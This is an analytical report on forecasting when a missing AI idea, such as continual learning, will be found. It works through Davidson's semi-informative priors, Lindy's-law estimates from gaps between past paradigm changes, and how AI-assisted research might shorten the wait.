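# Forecasting when a missing AI idea will be found, if AI helps to look for it

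## What has to be forecast when an idea is missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. Forecasts of its arrival usually start from the methods AI companies use today. These are large neural networks that learn first from huge collections of data (pretraining) and then from trial and reward (reinforcement learning), with a good deal of engineering built around them. Some forecasters expect these methods to reach AGI at a large enough scale. Others expect them to fall short at any scale without a further discovery about how to build AI. A missing idea is a discovery that AGI requires and that scaling present methods would not supply. The missing-idea case is the set of futures in which AGI needs such a discovery.

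People who run AI laboratories disagree about which case holds. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who had left Meta to found his own company, said that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to do "Nobel-level" scientific research within two years.

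The length of the wait needs a separate forecast, because AGI could be near even if an idea is missing. A sceptical essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six open problems and says AGI is as far off as their solutions, whose timing it calls hard to predict. But Hassabis spoke in December 2025 of five to ten years and by October 2026 of 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. As late as April, he still listed continual learning and memory as unsolved problems. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect a long wait.

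### Two abilities that may be missing

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience without losing what one already knew, as people do in a new job. Language models mostly lack this ability. Their weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed after release, and what a model picks up during a session is lost afterwards unless an outside program stores notes. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions.

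*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate this kind of learning from plain competence. In one task, an AI system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has deliberately obscure labels and lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A system that works this out early needs fewer queries later. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience, then divided the difference in performance by its room for improvement. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 given the full transcript of its earlier work. Programs built to manage memory did worse than this simple method.

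Newer models have not closed the gap. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system (Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code) cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores are harder to interpret, since a system can fail a level for reasons unrelated to learning. All the systems also ran with frozen weights and could learn only by keeping notes and reusable skills, so the results don't show how a model that updates its own weights would do.

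Forecasters also name sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives the example that people learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and adds that the term is probably a crude label for a tangle of abilities. The gap is easier to measure in language. According to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), children get roughly 10^7 to 10^8 words in early development, while many current models get 10^12 to 10^13, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children learn words at an increasing rate as their experience grows, while language models do not, even when they train on speech addressed to children.

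People still disagree about how large the gap is in general. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing neural networks, but grants that the comparison is hard to make precise.

### Why an idea differs from compute or engineering

Much past AI progress needed no new idea. Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in pretraining, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out, and new abilities appeared as OpenAI did more or less the same thing at larger scale. With enough money and chips, that kind of progress follows a fairly predictable schedule. When a new idea is needed, nobody knows beforehand how much work it will take to find, or whether current lines of research lead to it.

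Sample efficiency shows what it would mean for scale to fail. Larger models do learn more from each word, so one might hope to reach the human level by growing them. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* considers that hope: the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, frontier models perhaps 5 trillion parameters, and another factor of ten or a hundred might do. The trouble lies in the usual formula for a model's prediction error,

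L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The two terms add. A larger N shrinks the middle term and does nothing to the last one. With the constants that DeepMind published for its Chinchilla model, even an infinitely large model would still need roughly a tenth of the data to reach the same error. Against a gap of ten thousand or more, a factor of ten is small. The formula describes one family of methods, of course, and a new idea would be precisely something that changes the formula.

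The line between a missing idea and unfinished engineering is much less clear. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor and co-founder of a company that sells a remedy, attributes the lack of continual learning mainly to how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily to a fundamental limit of the architecture (Tech.eu, *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI*, 2026). Commenting on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt said that present models' weaknesses in checking their own work and learning from each attempt are more quantitative than qualitative, and he expected developers to get round poor sample efficiency with a collection of tricks. If the tricks suffice for AGI, that outcome counts as one reached by present methods, even if the tricks are inelegant. People may find out only afterwards whether an idea was missing.

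### The forecast as a weighted sum

A forecaster who is unsure which case holds can keep the two apart and add them up:

F(t) = w·F_present(t) + (1 − w)·F_missing(t)

Let F(t) be the chance that AGI exists by date t, and w the chance that present methods are enough to build it. If F_present(t) is the chance of AGI by t when present methods are enough, and F_missing(t) is the chance when they are not, then F(t) = w × F_present(t) + (1 − w) × F_missing(t). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which uses the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, similarly weights several hypotheses. What follows is about F_missing and takes w as given.

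Suppose somebody sets w at 60%, and thinks AGI by 2035 is 80% likely if present methods are enough and 20% likely if they are not. The total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. If help from AI raised the 20% to 50%, the total would rise to 68%, a moderate increase. The missing-idea case matters far more for late dates. Once F_present has reached 100%, AGI becomes 90% likely overall when F_missing reaches 75%.

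All these curves need an endpoint, and forecasters choose different ones, so their dates can lie years apart even when they agree about research. The meaning of "AGI" has slipped, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the AGI era in September 2026 while calling the term a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet's *Special Edition*. For Hassabis, AGI must have every cognitive capability that people have, up to the creativity of the best scientists and artists. The forecasting team Samotsvety, included in Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts, had in mind a machine that could pass for a top-5% human under hostile questioning. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as quickly and easily as a person, in any white-collar work. If continual learning is what is missing, his date comes closest to a forecast of F_missing,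 because its endpoint is the missing ability itself.

### How to read a forecast of a wait

The hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody finds the idea, given that nobody has found it yet. If the rate is a constant 5%, the chance that the idea is still missing after n years is 0.95^n. This falls to one half after about 13.5 years, which is the median wait. The chance that somebody has found the idea reaches 10% after about two years and 90% (the 90th percentile) after about 45 years. A forecaster who reports only the median hides most of this range.

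With a constant hazard rate, past failure doesn't change the expected remaining wait. If the median wait is 13.5 years at the start, it is still 13.5 years after 13.5 years without success. In many forecasts the rate falls over time instead, which gives the distribution a heavy tail, so very long waits keep a sizeable probability. In a simple heavy-tailed distribution with the same median, the probability that the idea is still missing after t years is 13.5/(13.5 + t), and the 90th percentile is about 120 years.

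The estimated chance of finding an idea in a given year can fall over time simply because the forecaster doesn't know how hard the idea is to find. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of being found each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The chance for the first year is then 10.5%. After ten years without success, the idea is probably hard, and the chance for the next year is down to about 3%. Patel expects a decline for a different reason, which is that training compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year beyond this decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easy ones would already have been found.

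Epoch AI found much heavier tails in models that reason from historical base rates than in models that extrapolate computing power and other known inputs. It explained that the very late dates most likely represent futures in which AGI takes several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. If the field needs two missing ideas instead of one, and each has an independent 5% chance of being found per year, the median wait rises from 13.5 years to about 24. If work on one can begin only after the other is found, the median is about 33 years.

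### Five parts of the wait

The wait in the missing-idea case breaks down into five quantities, each with its own evidence.

1. When the search starts in earnest. LeCun complains that everybody in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench", and while that trench pays, the work elsewhere may stay small.
2. How long the search would take at today's effort. The 5% in the example is a guess at this.
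3. How fast the effort grows, in researchers and in the computing power available for experiments.
4. How much AI speeds the search up. The evaluation group METR (2026) finds credible the many claims that AI has begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, but says it is hard to tell by how much.
5. How long the idea then takes to become a working system. Rewarding a model for correct answers to checkable problems sounds simple, yet by Patel's count two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model of that type.

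A research speed-up acts most directly on the search. With two years before the search begins, the 13.5-year median for the search itself, and three years of building afterwards, the median total wait is 18.5 years. If AI makes the search three times as fast and the hazard rate rises in proportion, which is a generous assumption, the median search drops to 4.5 years and the median total wait to 9.5, roughly half what it was. AI might also shorten the building stage, but that claim needs its own evidence.

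This report tests the argument that near-human AI would greatly shorten the wait for a missing idea. AI systems that cannot yet do everything may already be able to do much of AI research, and would then find the missing idea sooner. An *AI 2027* co-author made this argument in reply to Patel, and on that basis gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. But the AI may lack the very ability it needs to find the idea.

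How serious that is depends on what "near-human" means. It could describe a system that is strong in some areas and weak in others, rather than slightly below human level at everything. The systems of 2026 are very strong at coding and mathematics but weak elsewhere. The Tribune's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models to advance 'personal superintelligence' push* gives Meta's own figures for its model Muse Wonder Full, which scored 79.0 on a test of long coding tasks, 45.4 on business workflows and 13.1 on legal work. The three tests use different scales, so the size of the gaps between these abilities can't be read from the scores, but 13.1 was the best legal score in the comparison, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 8.6. A weakness in legal work would hardly slow a search for new learning algorithms, but a weakness in learning from a handful of expensive experiments might slow it a great deal.

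## Priors from the years and effort already spent

The 5% a year in the earlier examples was a guess at how hard the missing idea is to find. The most basic evidence that could replace the guess is how long people have already searched without success. Davidson (2021) used this kind of evidence to forecast AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI, and who has since heard only how much work went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then asks what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

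### From failed years to a forecast

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely. After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). AGI had 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

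Davidson rejects the 20% because, by the same rule, the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 should have thought AGI 50% likely within a year and 91% likely within ten, since there had been no failures yet. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

His remedy keeps the trials but replaces Laplace's starting assumption with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the possible values of the unknown chance. Two numbers determine the curve. The first-trial probability, p, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The larger the number of virtual successes, v, the less each failure lowers the estimate.

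The name "virtual successes" comes from a way of picturing the curve, as if somebody had already watched some imaginary trials, v of which succeeded. If successes make up a share p of those trials, there must be v/p of them in all. Each real failure then adds one trial and no success. After n failures, the share of successes, and so the chance for the next trial, is

v / (v/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where p = 1/2 and v = 1. Suppose instead that p is 1/100 and fifty years go by without success. The estimate drops to 1/600 if v = 0.1, to 1/150 if v = 1, and to 1/105 if v = 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 far too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the chance was one in a hundred, and the drop to 1/105 too small. He prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

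His central case for calendar years has p = 1/300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failure is 363/364 that year, 364/365 the year after, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels and leaves 363/379, about 95.8%. The chance of AGI within the sixteen years is the remaining 4.2%. For v = 1 there is a shortcut. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

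m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

This has the same heavy-tailed shape as the 13.5/(13.5 + t) curve in the earlier example, but the median remaining wait is far longer, at 363 years in the central case. If the search keeps failing for long enough, the median wait no longer depends on p and becomes roughly as long as the search has already lasted.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The forecast depends most on p. A p of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of finding the idea by 2036, and a p of 1/1000 gives 1.5%. Moving the start of the search from 1956 to 2000 only raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%.

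Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with four groups of past or current efforts. He put most trust in the group of technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field set out to build. His eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he estimated a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years of effort, which corresponds to p = 1/300. His optimistic estimate of 50% within fifty years corresponds to p = 1/50.

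Notable mathematical conjectures have the best data but, in his view, the least in common with AGI. An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He used the two remaining groups to set upper limits. If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI would, p should be below about 1/130. Giving every ambitious technology now under development a high p would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects, which suggests keeping p below 1/100.

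He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including the time from Babbage's computer designs to Turing's and ancient ambitions such as immortality, but he was unsure what values those would give. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is roughly his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have given about 15% for 2036.

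Past failure affects these forecasts less than one might expect. Somebody who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't justify it by pointing to 64 years without success, because even Laplace's rule leaves 20% after those years. Such a low figure has to come from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with. The failures do, however, keep the calendar-year forecast from rising much above 20%, however high p is.

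### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which twice as many people work on AI should count for more. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far and, separately, as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in about twenty years, which he considers far too confident.

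Counting trials by growth in researcher-years instead of by calendar years almost doubles the probability for the next sixteen years. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson assumes that p = 1/300 per year suits a field that grows at this rate. For AI he uses a faster rate of 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. Growth of 11% contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as growth of 4.3%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 trials. The next sixteen years are then worth 40 trials and the past 64 years are worth 159. The shortcut formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years.

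The extra past failures lower the estimate only a little because of the 300, but they would lower it a lot if p were high. As p rises, the result approaches 40/199, the same 20% ceiling as before. Steady growth multiplies past and future trials alike, so it raises the estimate most when the problem looked hard from the outset.

Compute can raise that ceiling, because its growth may accelerate. By Davidson's figures, the largest training computation grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, a pace that would add about 4.4 more by 2036. He assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. If spending on the largest training run also rose from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 billion, the total increase would be 6.3 factors of ten, and the ceiling would rise to 26%. If spending reached only $100 million, the increase would be 3.3 factors of ten and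 the ceiling 16%.

To convert between research and compute, he used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, total researcher-years roughly doubled, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. The compute estimate is also high partly because he gave half the weight to a very late start, around the time when developers first used as much compute as a human brain uses in two weeks, which leaves out most of the recorded failures.

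| What counts as a trial | Low estimate by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall forecast, Davidson started with a weight of 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of each definition according to how likely it had made AGI before 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). According to Epoch AI, his central curve reaches 10% around 2044 and does not reach 50% until after 2100.

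### Adapting the method to one missing idea

These are forecasts of AGI by any route. Davidson's 8% covers both futures in which scaling is enough and futures that need a discovery. He never conditions on scaling having failed, so his figure corresponds to F(t) in the weighted sum above, not to F_missing(t). To use his method for a missing idea, a forecaster has to change at least the start date and p.

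The count of failed years should leave out the early period, when failure is only weak evidence about later success. For an idea about how large neural networks could learn on the job, research in the 1960s is hardly relevant. A plausible start date is 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field turned to deep learning. Counting from then gives 14 failed years by 2026.

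The new p should be higher than 1/300, since one idea is only part of what AGI requires. In one version of Davidson's model, AGI consists of several independent parts, and people must achieve all of them. For AGI to keep its 25% chance within a hundred years, each part must be easier than the whole. Each part has a p of 1/100 if there are two parts, 1/30 if there are five, and 1/17 if there are ten. A p of 1/20 would fit about eight parts. Nobody knows how many parts there are, and equal difficulty is a simplifying assumption, but these figures suggest that 1/100 and 1/20 are reasonable values to try.

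With p = 1/100 and v = 1, the chance of finding the idea in the next ten years is 10/(100 + 14 + 9), or 8%. With p = 1/20, it is 10/(20 + 14 + 9), or 23%. The table shows how these chances change with the start date.

| First-trial probability | Search began in 1956 | Search began in 2012 | Search begins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 1/20 | 10% | 23% | 34% |

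The start date matters a lot if the idea looked fairly easy, but hardly at all if it looked very hard. Setting v = 0.5 lowers the 23% to 16%. The median waits are long, at 113 years for p = 1/100 and 33 years for p = 1/20. Even Laplace's p of 1/2, with the 2012 start, gives only a 40% chance over ten years and a median wait of 15 years. Anyone who expects the idea within five years needs some evidence besides the record of failed years.

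The definition of a trial also needs reconsidering, because Davidson's compute trials rest on the hypothesis that bigger training runs bring AGI closer. If an idea is missing, bigger runs don't supply it, so the definition that gave him his highest estimates no longer applies. The compute available for experiments might still matter, but it is a different quantity from the size of training runs. Researcher-years can still be used as trials. If work on the missing idea grew by 11% a year, and p again described a field growing at 4.3%, the 8% would rise to 16% and the 23% to 32%.

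### Objections

The assumption that every trial is equally likely to succeed looks false. It is unclear what would count as the first trial at building AGI, and early attempts at most inventions have practically no chance until other discoveries have been made. Inventors in ancient Greece, for example, could not have made an electric light bulb however long they tried. Davidson grants that the assumption is not literally true, but replies that a forecaster can start counting from when success became possible, and that the formula is just a way of spreading probability over the total effort required. He thinks that any other reasonable curve with the same inputs would change the 2036 result by less than a factor of two.

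That answer deals with the shape of the curve, but the forecast still depends entirely on p. This is a judgement about decades of effort, and the label "first trial" makes it look more precise than it is. For a single idea, the assumption of a constant chance per trial may be closer to the truth. Once electricity and vacuum pumps were available, Edison tested thousands of materials for his filament, and each test had about as much chance as the one before. The search for a missing AI idea could already be at that stage, or it could still need an earlier advance, as Edison's search needed the vacuum pump.

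A related worry is that AGI may take several steps, but Davidson found that this makes little difference to his forecast. When he held the hundred-year chance fixed, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring several parts shifts probability from the first years to later ones. He also tried steps that researchers must complete in order, with at most one success per year. After about fifty years, the yearly chance in that model was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

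Both results assume that we don't know how many steps are left and that there may be only one. If several definitely remain, the chance of success is much lower. In an illustration with p = 1/2 for each part and a start in 1956, the chance by 2036 is 20% with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. He thought it more plausible that several parts remain and that people have worked on them for only a few years, but he did not model that case, which is the relevant one here. With the 2012 start and p = 1/20, needing two independent ideas instead of one cuts the ten-year chance from 23% to about 5%. The chance would be somewhat higher if the same research tends to produce both.

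The years already spent on AI research may be poor evidence that AGI is hard, because a great deal of that research has gone into particular applications. But Davidson points out that the Dartmouth proposal already included simulating every aspect of intelligence, and that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI pursue AGI openly. The objection also has little effect on his forecast, since with p = 1/300, ignoring all 64 failed years raises the sixteen-year chance only from 4.2% to 5.1%.

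The objection is stronger for a missing idea, because p is higher and because most of the money since 2012 may have gone into making present methods work better. But allowing for irrelevant effort can raise or lower the forecast. Suppose only half of each year's effort since 2012 was relevant, so that 14 years count as 7. With p = 1/20, the ten-year chance rises from 23% to 28% if the whole field now turns to the search, but falls to 16% if the next ten years are also only half relevant.

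### The forecast in late 2026

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In his framework, the years since 2020 have therefore made AGI by 2036 less likely, whereas Hassabis has moved his forecast earlier.

The disagreement arises because the method ignores how capable AI systems are and how quickly they improve. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. Now it more likely makes them too low. His compute forecast also looks too low. In his central case, spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2036, which together with cheaper computing would increase training compute by about 4.3 factors of ten in sixteen years. If training compute has grown fourfold a year since 2020, the pace Patel expects to end with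 this decade, it has already increased by 3.6 factors of ten in six years.

The omission does less harm when forecasting a missing idea, because progress from scaling present methods is by definition not progress towards that idea. Someone who thinks continual learning needs a new idea can reasonably count 2020 to 2026 as six more failed years.

But better AI can speed up the search even when it isn't a step toward the idea, and the formula has no term for research done by AI. A rough way to add one is to count each future year as several trials. If AI help made each future year count as three, the ten-year chance with the 2012 start would rise from 8% to 21% for p = 1/100, and from 23% to 48% for p = 1/20. The median wait would fall from 113 years to 38 for p = 1/100, and from 33 years to 11 for p = 1/20.

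## Gaps between past changes of method

Davidson's forecast depends on a first-trial probability that nobody can observe. Another way to estimate the wait is to look at how often researchers have made comparable changes of method before. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the dates of such changes to argue that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

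### Alexander's estimate

Alexander dates neural networks themselves to the 1950s and then lists five landmarks on the way to today's language models:

- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between its input and its output
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers
- 2017: the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to turn a language model into a chatbot
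- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers

Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. On his reading, LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander therefore asks how long people should expect to wait for a change as large as the transformer, or one as large as deep learning.

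His answer uses Lindy's law, the rule that a wait will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the next change of that size should take about nine more years. For deep learning the figure is sixteen. If t is the number of years since the last such change, the rule in full is

P(wait longer than x) = t/(t + x)

Alexander gives the first two rows of this table, and the formula supplies the others.

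| Chance that the change has arrived | As large as the transformer (t = 9) | As large as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years (2029) | 5 years (2031) |
| 50% | 9 years (2035) | 16 years (2042) |
| 75% | 27 years (2053) | 48 years (2074) |
| 90% | 81 years (2107) | 144 years (2170) |

The early dates support his case, but the same rule that gives a 25% chance by 2029 also gives a 25% chance that the wait lasts beyond 2053. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound on the wait, because he expects growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI, to shorten it.

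### Where the rule comes from

Alexander explained the rule with geysers in an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Suppose you know nothing about geysers and learn that one last erupted ten minutes ago. It will probably erupt again within the hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle.

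The formula follows from the same assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two changes. If the whole gap has length T, the fraction that has already passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that this fraction is below any given value in that range therefore equals that value. The remaining wait is longer than x when T is greater than t + x, which means that t/T is less than t/(t + x). The probability of this is t/(t + x).

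In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) derives nearly the same curve by assuming that the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and that every rate up to some maximum is equally likely at first. Laplace's rule of succession applies the same argument to separate trials. After 14 years of failure, it gives a 40% chance of success in the next ten years, and Alexander's rule gives 42%.

Davidson's complaint that Laplace's rule makes early success look far too likely also applies to Alexander's rule. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given an 89% chance of another change that large by 2026, but Alexander counts none since. In 2009, when the multi-layer perceptron was 42 years old, the rule would have given only a 2% chance of an equally large change within a year, yet Alexander dates deep learning to just after that.

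These misses don't refute the rule. As Ord shows, someone who repeats the estimate every year will be too early in the first half of any gap and too late in the second half, so the errors balance whatever pattern the gaps follow. But estimates with balanced errors can still be mostly useless, as they are for human lifespans, which don't follow the rule.

The rule works best when the forecaster knows only the time since the last change. Ord points out that a forecaster who has information about other cases of the same kind should redo the calculation, which generally gives a different curve. Alexander's list gives that information because it records how long earlier gaps lasted. In his essay on geysers, he likewise offers the rule as a default for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better.

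The very late dates also depend on the assumption that the true hazard rate could be almost zero. Ord shows that the long tail eventually disappears if the rate certainly exceeds some minimum. Progress in airspeed records did stop. Engineers moved from propellers to jets and then to ramjets, but at about 3,500 km/h nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step, and the record still stands. AI companies have a much stronger reason to keep looking, so the 144-year figure in the table is less credible than the 5-year and 16-year figures.

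### A constant rate from the same dates

The gaps between Alexander's five landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The mean is about 14 years over all four gaps and under 5 years over the last three. If changes arrive at a constant rate with a mean gap of m years, the chance that none arrives in the next x years is e^(−x/m), and the median wait is 0.69m. The median wait is therefore about 10 years using all four gaps and about 3 years using the last three.

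The first of these is close to Alexander's nine years, but the 90th percentile is much lower, at 33 years instead of 81. Assuming a constant rate gives little probability to the next change being unusually hard.

Four gaps are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the rate is constant and the list is right, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap is about 6 to 52 years with all four gaps, and 2 to 23 years with only the last three.

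Ord's derivation extends to a compromise between the two methods. The forecaster again treats the rate as constant but unknown, and also counts the changes that have already happened. If n changes occurred in T years, the chance that none occurs in the next x years is

(T/(T + x))^(n + 1)

When n = 0, this formula is Alexander's rule. Each further recorded change raises the exponent and makes long waits less likely. The 59 years from 1967 to 2026 contain four changes after the first, which gives a median wait of 9 years and a 90th percentile of 35 years.

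All these constant-rate figures depend on the assumption that the landmarks are equally large. Alexander does not assume this, since he measures time from the transformer and skips the two later entries. If the missing idea is only as large as chain of thought, t is 2 and his rule gives a median of two years. If deep learning and the transformer are the only landmarks after 1967 large enough to count, the gaps are 43 and 7 years, with a mean of 25.

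| Method | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long again, since the transformer | 9 years | 81 years | 53% |
| As long again, since deep learning | 16 years | 144 years | 38% |
| Constant rate, last three gaps | 3 years | 11 years | 88% |
| Constant rate, all four gaps | 10 years | 33 years | 50% |
| Constant rate, only the two largest changes after 1967 | 17 years | 58 years | 33% |
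| Unknown rate, all four changes after 1967 | 9 years | 35 years | 54% |
| Unknown rate, only the two largest | 15 years | 68 years | 37% |

The median depends more on the choice of landmarks than on the choice of formula. A forecaster who thinks continual learning needs another training method, comparable to chain of thought, can reasonably use the short recent gaps, but one who thinks it needs a new kind of network should use the long ones.

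Help from AI raises the ten-year chance most when the estimate is based on long gaps. The threefold speed-up from the earlier examples would cut every wait in the table to a third of its length. If only the two largest changes count, the ten-year chance would rise from 33% to 70%. The estimate from the last three gaps is already 88%, so it could rise by at most 12 percentage points.

### The Median Group's count of insights

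In 2018, before GPT-3 showed how far existing ideas could go with more computing power, a research organisation called the Median Group published a precursor to this approach. The group listed major technical insights in the history of AI, defining an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what AI can do without using more resources. Users of its interactive model guess what share of all the insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long it will take to find the rest.

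In a simplified version, insights come at a steady pace. If people have found a share s of the insights AGI needs in T years, the rest will take T(1 − s)/s years. For the 70 years from 1956 to 2026, a share of 50% implies another 70 years, 80% implies 17.5 and 90% about 8. The total number of insights cancels out, so for a given T the forecast depends only on s, a guess that nobody can check until the search is over.

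If the forecaster instead assumes that exactly one insight is missing, the estimated wait depends on how many past insights are on the list. Ten insights in 70 years average one every seven years, while fifty average one every 17 months. But a longer list has to include smaller insights, and there is no reason to expect the missing one to be small.

### Which changes belong on the list

Alexander's gaps shrink steadily, from 43 years to 2. Discovery may have sped up, but people also remember recent work in more detail, and it is too early to know whether chain of thought will look as important in forty years as the multi-layer perceptron does now.

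The 43-year gap also depends partly on which advances are counted. Treating those years as a single gap leaves out Hopfield networks (1982), which can recall a stored pattern from part of it and which *AI Generations* (2025), a history of the field, counts as a major milestone. It also leaves out backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986, and the LSTM (1997), the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Adding these three cuts the mean gap from about 14 years to 8, because the 57 years between 1967 and 2024 then contain seven gaps instead of four.

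Alexander also chose the entries with hindsight. He lists the ancestors of language models, so every entry is an idea that succeeded. Someone making such a list in 1980 would probably have included the rule-based expert systems of the day, and would have measured the gaps in a line of research that contributed little to the systems of 2026. If AGI needs an idea from outside the research that led to language models, the gaps in Alexander's list may be a poor guide to how long that idea will take to find.

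Marcus had already raised the question of what counts as a paradigm shift in a 2022 exchange with Alexander. He put the chance that AI needed one at 90% in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, against Alexander's 60%, but said it was hard to define. He would have counted a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory that it can read and write. Some of the 2026 AI agents that keep notes in files arguably come close to this. Two people could therefore agree about everything researchers have done since 2022 and still disagree about whether the last paradigm shift happened two or nine years ago.

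A change of method can also come long after its main idea. Backpropagation was well known for more than twenty years before Alexander's date for modern deep learning. Attention lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014, three years before the transformer made it the core of the design. *AI Generations* says deep learning could not have taken off without the algorithms of earlier decades.

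A gap between landmarks may measure how long an existing idea went unused for lack of faster computers, more data or somebody willing to try it at scale. If the idea that AGI needs is already in an old paper, the wait for it could be short even if new ideas are rare. AI would then help more by testing many neglected proposals than by inventing new ones.

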